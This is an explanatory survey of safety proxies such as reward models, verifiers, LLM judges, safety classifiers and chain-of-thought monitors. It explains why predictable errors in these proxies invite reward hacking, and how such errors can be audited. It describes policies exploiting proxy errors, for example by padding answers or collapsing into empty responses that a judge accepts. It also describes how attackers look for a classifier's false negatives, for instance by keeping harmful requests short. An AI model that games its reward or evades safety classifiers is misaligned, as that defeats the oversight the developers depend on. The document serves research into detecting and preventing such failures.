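# Predictable errors in safety proxies as a warning sign of exploitability

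## Safety proxies, their errors and optimization pressure

A safety proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is impractical to check directly. AI developers cannot have experts study every response a model gives in training, or every conversation it has with the public, so they rely on programs and trained models that score, pass, flag or describe its behaviour. Some of the mistakes these proxies make follow a pattern. This matters because training a model for a high score can teach it to produce the responses that the proxy scores too high.

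Suppose an essay grader marks out of ten, giving short essays one point less than they deserve and long essays one point more. If half the essays are short and half are long, his marks are right on average. One writer submits a short essay that deserves a 6 and gets a 5. She notices that classmates with longer essays get higher marks, so she pads hers. The padding makes the essay slightly worse, so it now deserves a 5.5, but it gets a 6.5. Once every writer has learned to do this, all the essays are long, and the grader's average error has risen from zero to one point even though he marks the same way as before.

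The SAT, the American college admission test, added a 25-minute essay in 2005. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the Los Angeles Times (*New SAT*) that he could guess a sample essay's score from its length, "even from across a room". According to UPI (2010), a student named Milo scored higher on his second attempt with an essay that was longer and, he thought, worse. He then collected line counts and scores from fellow students, and in 115 samples the longer essays almost always scored higher. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a study by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw of the College Board, which runs the test, found a weaker link. Word count explained 39% of the variance in scores across 2,820 essays. The study also pointed out that a writer needs some length to develop a point of view, which graders are supposed to reward. So length predicted the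 score, but nobody had shown that it predicted the *error* in the score. Testing that requires essays whose real quality is known or held fixed, and Kobrin and colleagues suggested writing versions that differ only in length.

### What the proxies take in and put out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score representing how much a person would like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists countable features of the text that can raise the score whether or not the response is helpful: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

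In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias, the sort of test that the SAT essay lacked. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or padded. All five models failed. An older one favoured padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, scored padded correct answers so low that concise wrong answers could outscore them.

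A verifier takes a question and a response, usually with an answer key or a set of software tests, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail as a proxy for correctness. Even a simple verifier can make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings of characters.

Where no answer key or test exists, developers often prompt a second language model to judge the response. The judge receives the prompt, the response and perhaps a written rubric, and its verdict replaces an expert's. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that training then targets one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

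A safety classifier takes a user's request, the model's answer, or both, and returns a probability that the content is harmful. The system blocks the exchange if that probability is above a set threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at Anthropic to guard its Claude models. It evaluates the answer piece by piece as the model generates it, always together with the request that prompted it.

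Monitors do a similar job for a model's behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as a system that takes the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, plus other relevant information, and flags interactions that look suspicious. Developers can then block the response, replace it or examine it further. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes these monitors from output monitors, which don't use the reasoning, and from monitors that receive only the prompt.

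Unlike the other proxies, which give verdicts, a sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activations (the numbers passing through the network at a given point) as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, a person can name each of these features. Researchers treat the sum as a readable stand-in for the model's internal state.

### Residuals, false positives and false negatives

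The true objective is whatever the proxy's builders meant it to measure, such as careful human judgement or actual correctness. The residual is the proxy's output minus the true value on one input. For the grader, it is plus one on a long essay and minus one on a short essay. Wang and colleagues use the same difference with the opposite sign and call it the proxy gap. For a sparse autoencoder, the residual is a list of numbers, the activation minus its reconstruction. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so they need to be shifted before they are compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses averaged zero.

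The residual of a pass-or-fail proxy has only two nonzero values, one for false positives, where the verifier passes a wrong answer, and one for false negatives, where it fails a correct answer. The balance between these errors varies widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a standard mathematics test in which a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model in the same role passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones.

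For safety classifiers, the terms are reversed because "positive" means harmful. A false positive is a harmless request that the system refuses, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. Somebody trying to beat a classifier therefore looks for its false negatives, whereas somebody trying to beat a verifier looks for its false positives. Published error rates often cover only one kind of error. The system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05% of production traffic, which caps the share of ordinary use that it can wrongly refuse but doesn't measure how much harmful content it misses. According to Korbak and colleagues, accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a monitor is. They say frequent false alarms are tolerable when the system can easily generate another response, and most of the danger may lie in cases where a person or a model is trying to evade the monitor.

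### Random and predictable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic verifier errors. An error is random if, given the true verdict, it does not depend on the question or the response. For example, a checker makes random errors if it passes each wrong answer with probability 10% and fails each correct answer with probability 20%, even though the two rates differ. An error is systematic if it is determined by the question and the response, as when the checker passes any response that contains a certain word. Random error rates stay the same throughout training because the model can't do anything to cause the errors. The rate of a systematic error can rise or fall as the model learns to trigger or avoid it.

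The condition "given the true verdict" is needed because a feature can predict a proxy's verdict without the proxy being wrong. Essay length, for example, may predict a grade because better writers write more. Length points to an error by the grader only if it still predicts the grade among essays of equal quality.

Most verifiers and reward models are deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, so every error they make is a function of the input. But errors differ in whether anyone can forecast them. An error is predictable, in a testable sense, if a stated class of predictors can forecast it from the input on fresh data. An auditor is such a predictor, a model or function fitted to the proxy's residuals. Predictability therefore depends on both the proxy and the auditor. For example, an auditor that only counts words will detect the grader's bias towards length but miss a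 bias towards flattery.

Many of the patterns in proxy errors come from human raters. *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of obstacles published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early statement of this worry, describing raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A reward model that learns accurately from these raters also learns their errors, and adding more data of the same kind does not remove them. Length is the standard example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that longer responses are over-represented among those annotators chose in preference datasets, so a reward model can better predict these choices by treating length as quality.

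### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs for a high proxy score. Of the methods in common use, reinforcement learning applies the most. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes several responses to a prompt, and the proxy scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring responses more likely, repeating this over many prompts. Egashira and colleagues used four responses per question and 32,000 questions in a run. The algorithm rewards a higher score equally whether it comes from quality or from the proxy's error. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, which keeps the policy closer to responses the proxy has encountered before. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training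 early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Optimization pressure rises slowly with n, so Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples in one test.

The remaining kind of optimization pressure comes from people. Users who want something that a safety filter blocks can reword the request, keep the wording that works and pass it on. This shifts the inputs that reach the filter towards its errors, even though nobody trains a model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that adversaries find new attacks on defences that used to work, and their own tests subjected the classifiers to more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people. Milo and his line counts are another example of this kind of pressure.

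All of this falls under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe four mechanisms behind the law, as classified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional mechanism, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. In the extremal mechanism, strong selection reaches unusual cases where the measure and goal no longer correlate. In the causal mechanism, the measure and goal merely share a cause, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. In the adversarial mechanism, other agents game the measure. The damage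 depends partly on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed, but a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers when extreme errors are common enough.

A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts numbers on the general point. A model has three possible responses to a prompt:

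| Response | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks informative on ordinary output because C is rare and the proxy ranks A above B. The average true quality of this output is 0.74. Choosing the best of four responses by proxy score raises it to about 0.84, because the choice is nearly always between A and B. Choosing the best of a hundred lowers it to about 0.47. The proxy's error on C is the same, but C now appears in 87% of the batches and is chosen whenever it appears.

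Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in language models. They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized against the smaller ones. The score from the large model rose at first and later fell.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy's score without advancing the true objective, or while harming it. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that, over all stochastic policies, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that nearly every proxy fails this standard, so it cannot separate reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. The paper argues for a definition with a threshold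 of true reward, below which the behaviour counts as hacking. Under either definition, knowing only that a proxy could be hacked is much less useful to a developer than some sign of which proxies will be hacked, and through which errors.

### The claim

Predictable errors in a safety proxy are a possible warning sign of exploitability, because an optimizer might learn the same error patterns that an auditor can learn from the input. The claim is that an optimizer working against the proxy will exploit its errors if they are predictable. However, predictability alone does not make an error exploitable. The error must also favour the optimizer and have a trigger, which is a property of the response that makes the proxy err in a fixed direction and that the optimizer can find and reproduce.

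A predictable error can be a false alarm, because it may go unexploited. Gupta and Joshi report a case from MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. Its original tests passed 15.3% of sampled programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were actually wrong. Auditing 16 samples per task was enough to predict where the original tests would reward wrong code. Yet the wrongly rewarded share did not grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on held-out problems did not change.

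An audit can also miss the warning sign. In another case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judged mathematics answers as simply right or wrong, and in five of ten training runs the policy collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which the judge accepted. Training led the policy to this flaw without anyone pointing it out. An auditor might have found it beforehand, but only by testing empty responses, which a starting model presumably produces rarely. Auditors measure a proxy's errors on a chosen set of inputs, the audit distribution. During training, the proxy scores whatever the policy has learned to write, the policy-induced distribution, which can be very different. For one verifier that worked without an answer key, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers grew stronger.

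## Why optimization amplifies some errors and averages out others

A response's proxy score j is the sum of its true value V and a residual X. A policy can raise j by raising V, by raising X, or by raising one more than it lowers the other. For the most common kind of training, we can determine which happens with a short calculation.

### Where training leads

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

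average proxy score − (1/β) × drift from the starting policy

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: for each response that the new policy gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, then average. β is the optimization pressure, since a larger β means a weaker penalty. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the solution is an exponential tilt of the starting policy:

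π_β(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β j(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of response y, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula turns the objective into (ln Z − D)/β, where D is the KL divergence of a policy from π_β. D is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so π_β maximizes the objective. Real training may stop before reaching π_β, so the formula describes the policy that training moves toward, not the policies along the way.

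Under the formula, the odds of one response over another are their starting odds times exp(β × the gap between their scores), as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, spells out. Suppose a model gives plain answers 90% of the time and padded answers 10%. A plain answer is worth 1 and scores 1 on the proxy. A padded answer is worth 0.5 but scores 2, so the proxy overrates it by 1.5.

| Pressure β | Padded share | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
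|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 0.65 |

A slight increase in β makes responses that score above the current average likelier and the rest less likely, in proportion to their distance from that average. Weighting these changes by V gives the rate at which the average true value moves:

rate of change of mean V = Cov(V, j) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X)

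Var(V) is the variance in true value among the responses the policy currently gives. It is never negative, and it represents the good that selection can do by favouring better responses over worse ones. Cov(V, X) measures whether the proxy tends to overrate good responses or bad ones. Overrating good responses speeds up the improvement, while overrating bad ones works against it. More pressure does net harm once Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V), which means that the error falls, on average, by more than one point for each extra point of true value. Plain answers have a true value 0.5 higher than padded ones and an error 1.5 lower. At the start, Var(V) is 0.0225 and Cov(V, X) is −0.0675, so mean true value falls at a rate of 0.045 per unit of β. The fall is steepest, at 0.125 per unit of β, when half the answers are padded.

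Both terms refer to the current policy, so measurements on the starting model's responses give the slope only at β = 0. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from a traffic simulation. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the proxy tracked the true reward well in ordinary driving. The trained policy learned to do this, which earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same covariance identity to show that a smaller β slows a policy's movement towards problem cases, but cannot guarantee a change of direction without information about which cases those are.

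### Fresh noise and fixed errors

The residual can combine an average error specific to the response with fresh noise that averages zero and changes each time the proxy scores that response. Only the average error appears in the tilt formula, because the training objective averages over many scorings. If the error on padded answers were only fresh noise, they would score 0.5 on average, and at β = 3 their share would fall to about 2% instead of rising to 69%.

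Random errors also average out inside the training algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score. Noise makes some of these changes too large and others too small, but the errors cancel over many samples. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that independent zero-mean noise leaves the expected update unchanged and only adds variance. The paper then examines the tradeoff, under a fixed budget, between collecting a few precise scores and many noisy ones. *ReDit* (2025) deliberately adds random noise to rewards, on the grounds that the extra variance keeps the policy changing when the original updates are close to zero.

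A fixed error doesn't average out, because it shifts the score in the same direction every time. But a model rarely writes the same long response twice, so an error tied to one exact wording has little effect on training. An error tied to padding or flattery recurs across thousands of different responses. This is the best reason to expect predictability and exploitability to go together, since an auditor also needs a property that many responses share in order to predict errors.

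Pass-or-fail verifiers need a small correction to this account. Their random errors do not average zero, because a verifier can only err upwards on a wrong answer and downwards on a correct one. Averaged over the errors, a wrong answer earns the false positive rate and a correct answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

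A verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones thus keeps 0.7 of the signal (J = 0.7). In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training without a drift penalty and found that the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is positive, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. They then trained a small model to write Python programs, flipping the verifier's verdicts at various rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

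*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a drift penalty, a policy trained with random flips still improves on its starting point but settles at a lower accuracy than it would without them. The tilt formula suggests why, since shrinking every score gap by a factor of J while keeping the penalty fixed is like training at a lower β. So random errors weaken the pull towards good answers without creating a pull towards bad ones.

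Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the verifier's rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were flipped. However, another model collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) compared different kinds of error at the same overall rate in models that reward themselves. Errors that depended on the policy's own outputs did substantially more damage than independent errors, and rewarding too much did more damage than rewarding too little.

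### Picking the best of many

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the candidates. In the example above, it returns a padded answer whenever at least one candidate is padded, which happens 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% with sixteen. These figures would be the same if padded answers scored 1.01 instead of 2. Under the tilt formula, that smaller advantage would leave the padded share at about 10% even at β = 3. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies in training, because multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant.

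Noise also matters more here, because best-of-n usually scores each candidate only once, so a candidate can win through a lucky score. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose again that padded answers score 0.5 on average and plain ones 1, but with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 added to each score. The best of two is then padded about 7.5% of the time, compared with 1% without noise. That is still below the original 10%, so this noise weakens the selection against padding but doesn't reverse it.

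A fixed error can reverse the gain from optimization, even if it affects only a few responses. Khalaf and colleagues collected 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that equalled the true reward except in a top slice of scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As n, the number of responses the proxy chose from, grew, the true reward of the chosen response rose and then collapsed. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) explains that, in general, a larger n makes the choice depend more on the extreme top of the score distribution, where proxies can be most miscalibrated.

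A softer version of best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. Hsu and colleagues identify its target as the same exponential tilt that training with a KL penalty aims for. Khalaf and colleagues accordingly conclude that more optimization pressure stops helping when the covariance between a response's true reward and its percentile by proxy score reaches zero.

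### Heavy tails and independence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) whether a KL penalty can keep a proxy's errors in check. The answer depends partly on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, but an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ is heavy-tailed.

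With that heavy-tailed error, one response in a trillion has an error above 10,000. Suppose a policy makes such responses a billion times more likely, so that they appear once in a thousand. This adds at least 10 points to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 because 99.9% of the policy's behaviour has barely changed. If the chance of exceeding t were the light-tailed e^(−t), making errors above 10,000 appear once in a thousand responses would require a divergence of about 10.

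Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, for any heavy-tailed proxy score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. If true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting one can have hardly any more of it. They call this combination of a very high score and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". The tilt formula fails here because Z is infinite for every positive β. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

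They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. The covariance identity makes this plausible. If V and X start out independent, tilting by exp(β(V + X)) keeps them independent, so Cov(V, X) stays at zero and mean true value rises at the rate Var(V). Some of the policy's drift still goes into raising X, but raising X does not reduce V.

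Independence is a strong assumption. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, called it implausible because proxies behave differently in different domains. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of inanimate copies of people.

Nor is it enough that the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, since excellent responses are much rarer. However strict the selection, true value does not keep growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the stated distributions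 imply 1, because selection favours the top of the error-prone range.)

To find out which case applies in practice, the same researchers examined two open reward models, a small one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found nothing that a policy could exploit at low divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 and raised the average score by a few hundredths of a point. These tests measured the tails of the score rather than the error, but a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error.

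The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and value, because policies that seek high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. They concede that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models. Still, on this evidence the main danger is a negative relation between error and value, the Cov(V, X) term, rather than rare, very large errors.

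Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, later dropped the independence assumption. When V and X are jointly normal, they find that the average true value of responses scoring above a high threshold m is about

m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(j)

Tilting a joint normal distribution moves the averages but leaves the variances and covariances alone, so by the covariance identity, true value can only go steadily up or steadily down. A rise followed by a fall, as in Gao's experiments, means that the relation between error and value changed during optimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed case where large errors fall mainly on poor responses. There, selecting for the proxy drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. If both value and error are heavy-tailed,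 almost anything can happen without further assumptions about how the two are related, as a reply under the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* explains.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy much more heavily for making a rare response far more likely. For the one-in-a-trillion responses above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 14, while the KL divergence is about 0.02. For a broad family of heavy tails that are lighter than a power law, they prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy score can rise, and that under best-of-n the score grows only as a power of log n. In their experiments, including attacks that searched for high-scoring token sequences, the Rényi penalty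 kept proxy and true reward closer together than the KL penalty did.

### Errors along the way

The tilt formula does not account for the path that training takes, and some errors matter mainly because of their effect on that path. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and learns from exact gradients with no drift penalty. They sorted errors by their effect on the growth of true reward.

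| Class | The proxy's mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Scores a bad response above the best one | Can cause reward hacking |
| Harmful | Gives a middling score to a bad response that is commoner than the best one | Can stall the policy near the bad response |
| Benign | Gives a wrong score below the starting average | The response generally gains no probability, so little is lost unless it was the best one |
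| Benign | Gives a wrong score to a response that is very rare at the start | Has little influence within a limited training time |
| Beneficial | Gives a low score to a mediocre response that is commoner than the best one | Can help the policy reach the best response sooner |

The stalling comes from how policy gradients work. In the simplest case, training pushes up a response in proportion to its current probability times its score's lead over the average. Suppose the best response scores 1 and starts at 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and starts at 20%, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.62, so the leads are 1.62 and 1.42. But the mediocre response is 20 times as likely, so its push is more than 17 times as strong. Once it dominates, the average is close to 0.8 and the best response leads by only about 0.2. Its probability is also tiny by then, so it grows very slowly. Shang and colleagues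 prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy avoids this delay.

They saw a similar problem when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction started out much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including some where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

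Errors on rare responses are also not always harmless. The guarantee requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with training time, so it is of little use for long runs. Under a strong enough tilt toward high scores, even a very rare response can end up with most of the probability if it scores highest.

Finally, Shang and colleagues tested whether the classification helps choose a reward model. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The usual benchmark measure, ranking accuracy, counts how often a reward model prefers the better response. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse responses all score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain ranking accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

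## Testing whether a proxy's errors can be predicted

An auditor's predictions need to be tested on new responses, because a table of a deterministic proxy's errors on 1,000 labelled responses would match all 1,000 perfectly but be no help in predicting the next one. How well an auditor can predict errors on new responses depends on the kind of auditor and on how much labelled data it learns from. A few hundred labels may be enough to find an error that rises steadily with length, while a subtler pattern may take a large neural network and many thousands of labels. If the errors depended on a cryptographic hash of the response, no practical auditor could predict them, even though a short program produces them.

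### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned this idea into a test. Their aim was fairness: they wanted to find groups of people for whom a classifier works badly, without knowing the groups in advance. Let f(x) be the proxy's output on input x, and y the true value, so that f(x) − y is the residual. Let C be a class of tests, where each test c assigns every input a number between −1 and 1. The proxy is multiaccurate if, for every c in C,

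|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α

Here E is the average over inputs and α is a tolerance. (Kim and colleagues leave out the absolute value, which makes no difference if C contains the negative of each of its tests.)

The simplest test equals 1 on some group of inputs and 0 elsewhere. The essay grader who gives long essays one point too many and short essays one point too few passes a test that equals 1 on every essay, because his errors average zero. A test that equals 1 only on long essays gives 0.5, since half the essays are long and each has an error of 1, so he fails for any α below 0.5. The formula multiplies a group's average error by the group's share of the inputs, so a smaller group can have a larger average error and still pass. With α = 0.01, the average error can be as large as 0.1 in a group that makes up 10% of inputs, and as large as 1 in a group that makes up 1%.

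Some proxies, such as safety classifiers, output probabilities. Ordinary calibration requires that 70% of the requests given a 70% probability of being harmful are harmful. A classifier can meet this requirement and still have predictable errors. Suppose it gives every request a probability of 50%, and that half of all requests are long. If 30% of the short requests and 70% of the long ones are harmful, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but it underestimates the probability of harm for long requests by an average of 20 percentage points.

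Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in the class. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, express this by letting the tests depend on the proxy's output as well as on the input. The condition is stronger than calibration and multiaccuracy combined, as another classifier shows. This one gives scores of 40% and 60%, and a quarter of all requests fall into each combination of score and length:

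| Score | Short requests that are harmful | Long requests that are harmful | All requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The last column matches the scores, so the classifier is calibrated. It is also multiaccurate for length, because short and long requests both have an average score of 50% and are harmful 50% of the time. But it is not multicalibrated, because half of the short requests that score 40% are harmful. An attacker who wants harmful requests to score low would therefore benefit from keeping them short.

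### Running an audit

An audit for multiaccuracy goes as follows:

1. Collect true values for a sample of inputs, from a source more reliable than the proxy. If the labels come from the raters whose choices trained the proxy, any error that both make cancels out of the residual and stays hidden.
2. Split the sample in two and compute the residual on every input.
3. Fit an auditor to the residuals in one half.
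4. On the other half, multiply the auditor's forecast by the residual, take the average and put a confidence interval around it.
5. If the average is clearly above α, subtract the forecast from the proxy's output and repeat with fresh data, since a large pattern can hide smaller ones. Otherwise stop.

Suppose a reward model's residuals average +0.4 on the longest 20% of answers and −0.1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The overall mean is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0, so a developer who labels 1,000 answers and checks only that mean will find nothing wrong. But about 200 of the answers are long, so the standard error of their average is 1/√200, or about 0.07, and the excess of 0.4 is 5.7 standard errors from zero. This assumes the developer chose the length cutoff beforehand. If the developer uses half the data to find the cutoff, the other half contains only about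 100 long answers, and the expected excess is 4 standard errors.

Length explains only about 4% of the variance in these residuals, so the error would look negligible in an audit that reported variance explained. But a policy could exploit the error by writing only long answers.

Rare triggers are much harder to find. If the excess of 0.4 occurred on only 1% of answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the excess would be 1.3 standard errors. Reaching five standard errors would take about 156 such answers, which would mean labeling nearly 16,000 answers chosen at random.

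An auditor can also predict residuals when the error rate depends only on the true value and the errors are otherwise random. For example, the earlier verifier, which randomly passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, has an average residual of +0.1 on wrong answers and −0.2 on correct ones. The average is −0.17 on easy questions, where 90% of answers are correct, and +0.07 on hard questions, where 10% are correct. Difficulty therefore predicts the residual, even though a policy cannot trigger the errors. To avoid this false alarm, the developer can audit correct and wrong answers separately, or compare answers of equal quality, as Fein and colleagues did when they padded correct answers.

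### Searching many patterns at once

An auditor that checks many groups will find some apparent patterns in a proxy's errors by chance. Even if there were no real patterns, 58 separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce about three false alarms. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes two ways to deal with this. Both work on a black-box model and let the auditor define groups by the true outcome as well as the input.

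One method puts a confidence bound on every group at once. The auditor redraws the audit sample many times, with replacement, and each time records the largest gap between a group's redrawn average and its original one, scaled so that tiny groups don't dominate. The 95th percentile of these largest gaps gives a margin of error that covers all the groups together. Cherian and Candès applied this method to a model that outputs ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input and could state with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1. A developer could use the same method to certify that no pattern on a list shifts a proxy's score by more than some limit.

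The other method flags suspect groups and limits the expected share of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès used it on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with data on 6,781 people in 58 groups formed by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate appeared to be more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. This weaker guarantee suits an early search, where a false flag leads only to some wasted investigation. Both guarantees are asymptotic, so they are only approximate in small samples.

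Strong patterns easily remain significant after this kind of correction. In the length example, chance alone would produce a gap of 5.7 standard errors less than once in ten million tests. Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of labels an audit needs. The bound for each round grows with 1/α², so halving the tolerance α quadruples it. For a finite list of tests, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from a thousand tests to a million roughly doubles it.

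### Small auditors and large models

Kim and colleagues tried their method on a neural network they had trained on more than 200,000 photos to classify faces as male or female. The network was 98.4% accurate on new photos from the same collection. On a smaller collection balanced by gender and skin colour, it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and no light-skinned men.

The auditor was a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. It learned from 855 labelled faces, using a compressed description of each image with no labels for race or skin colour. In the first round, the faces it marked as most affected were all women, and those it marked as least affected were men in suits, which suggests that the network had learned to treat a suit as a sign of a man. After one correction subtracted this larger pattern, the faces the auditor marked as most affected were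 all dark-skinned women.

They ran the same procedure on two other tasks, with small decision trees as auditors. Neither the original models nor the auditors received the attributes that define the groups in the last column.

| Task | Labels for the audit | Overall error, before and after correction | Error in the worst group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photos | 855 | 9.9%, 3.9% | 39.8%, 12.5% (dark-skinned women) |
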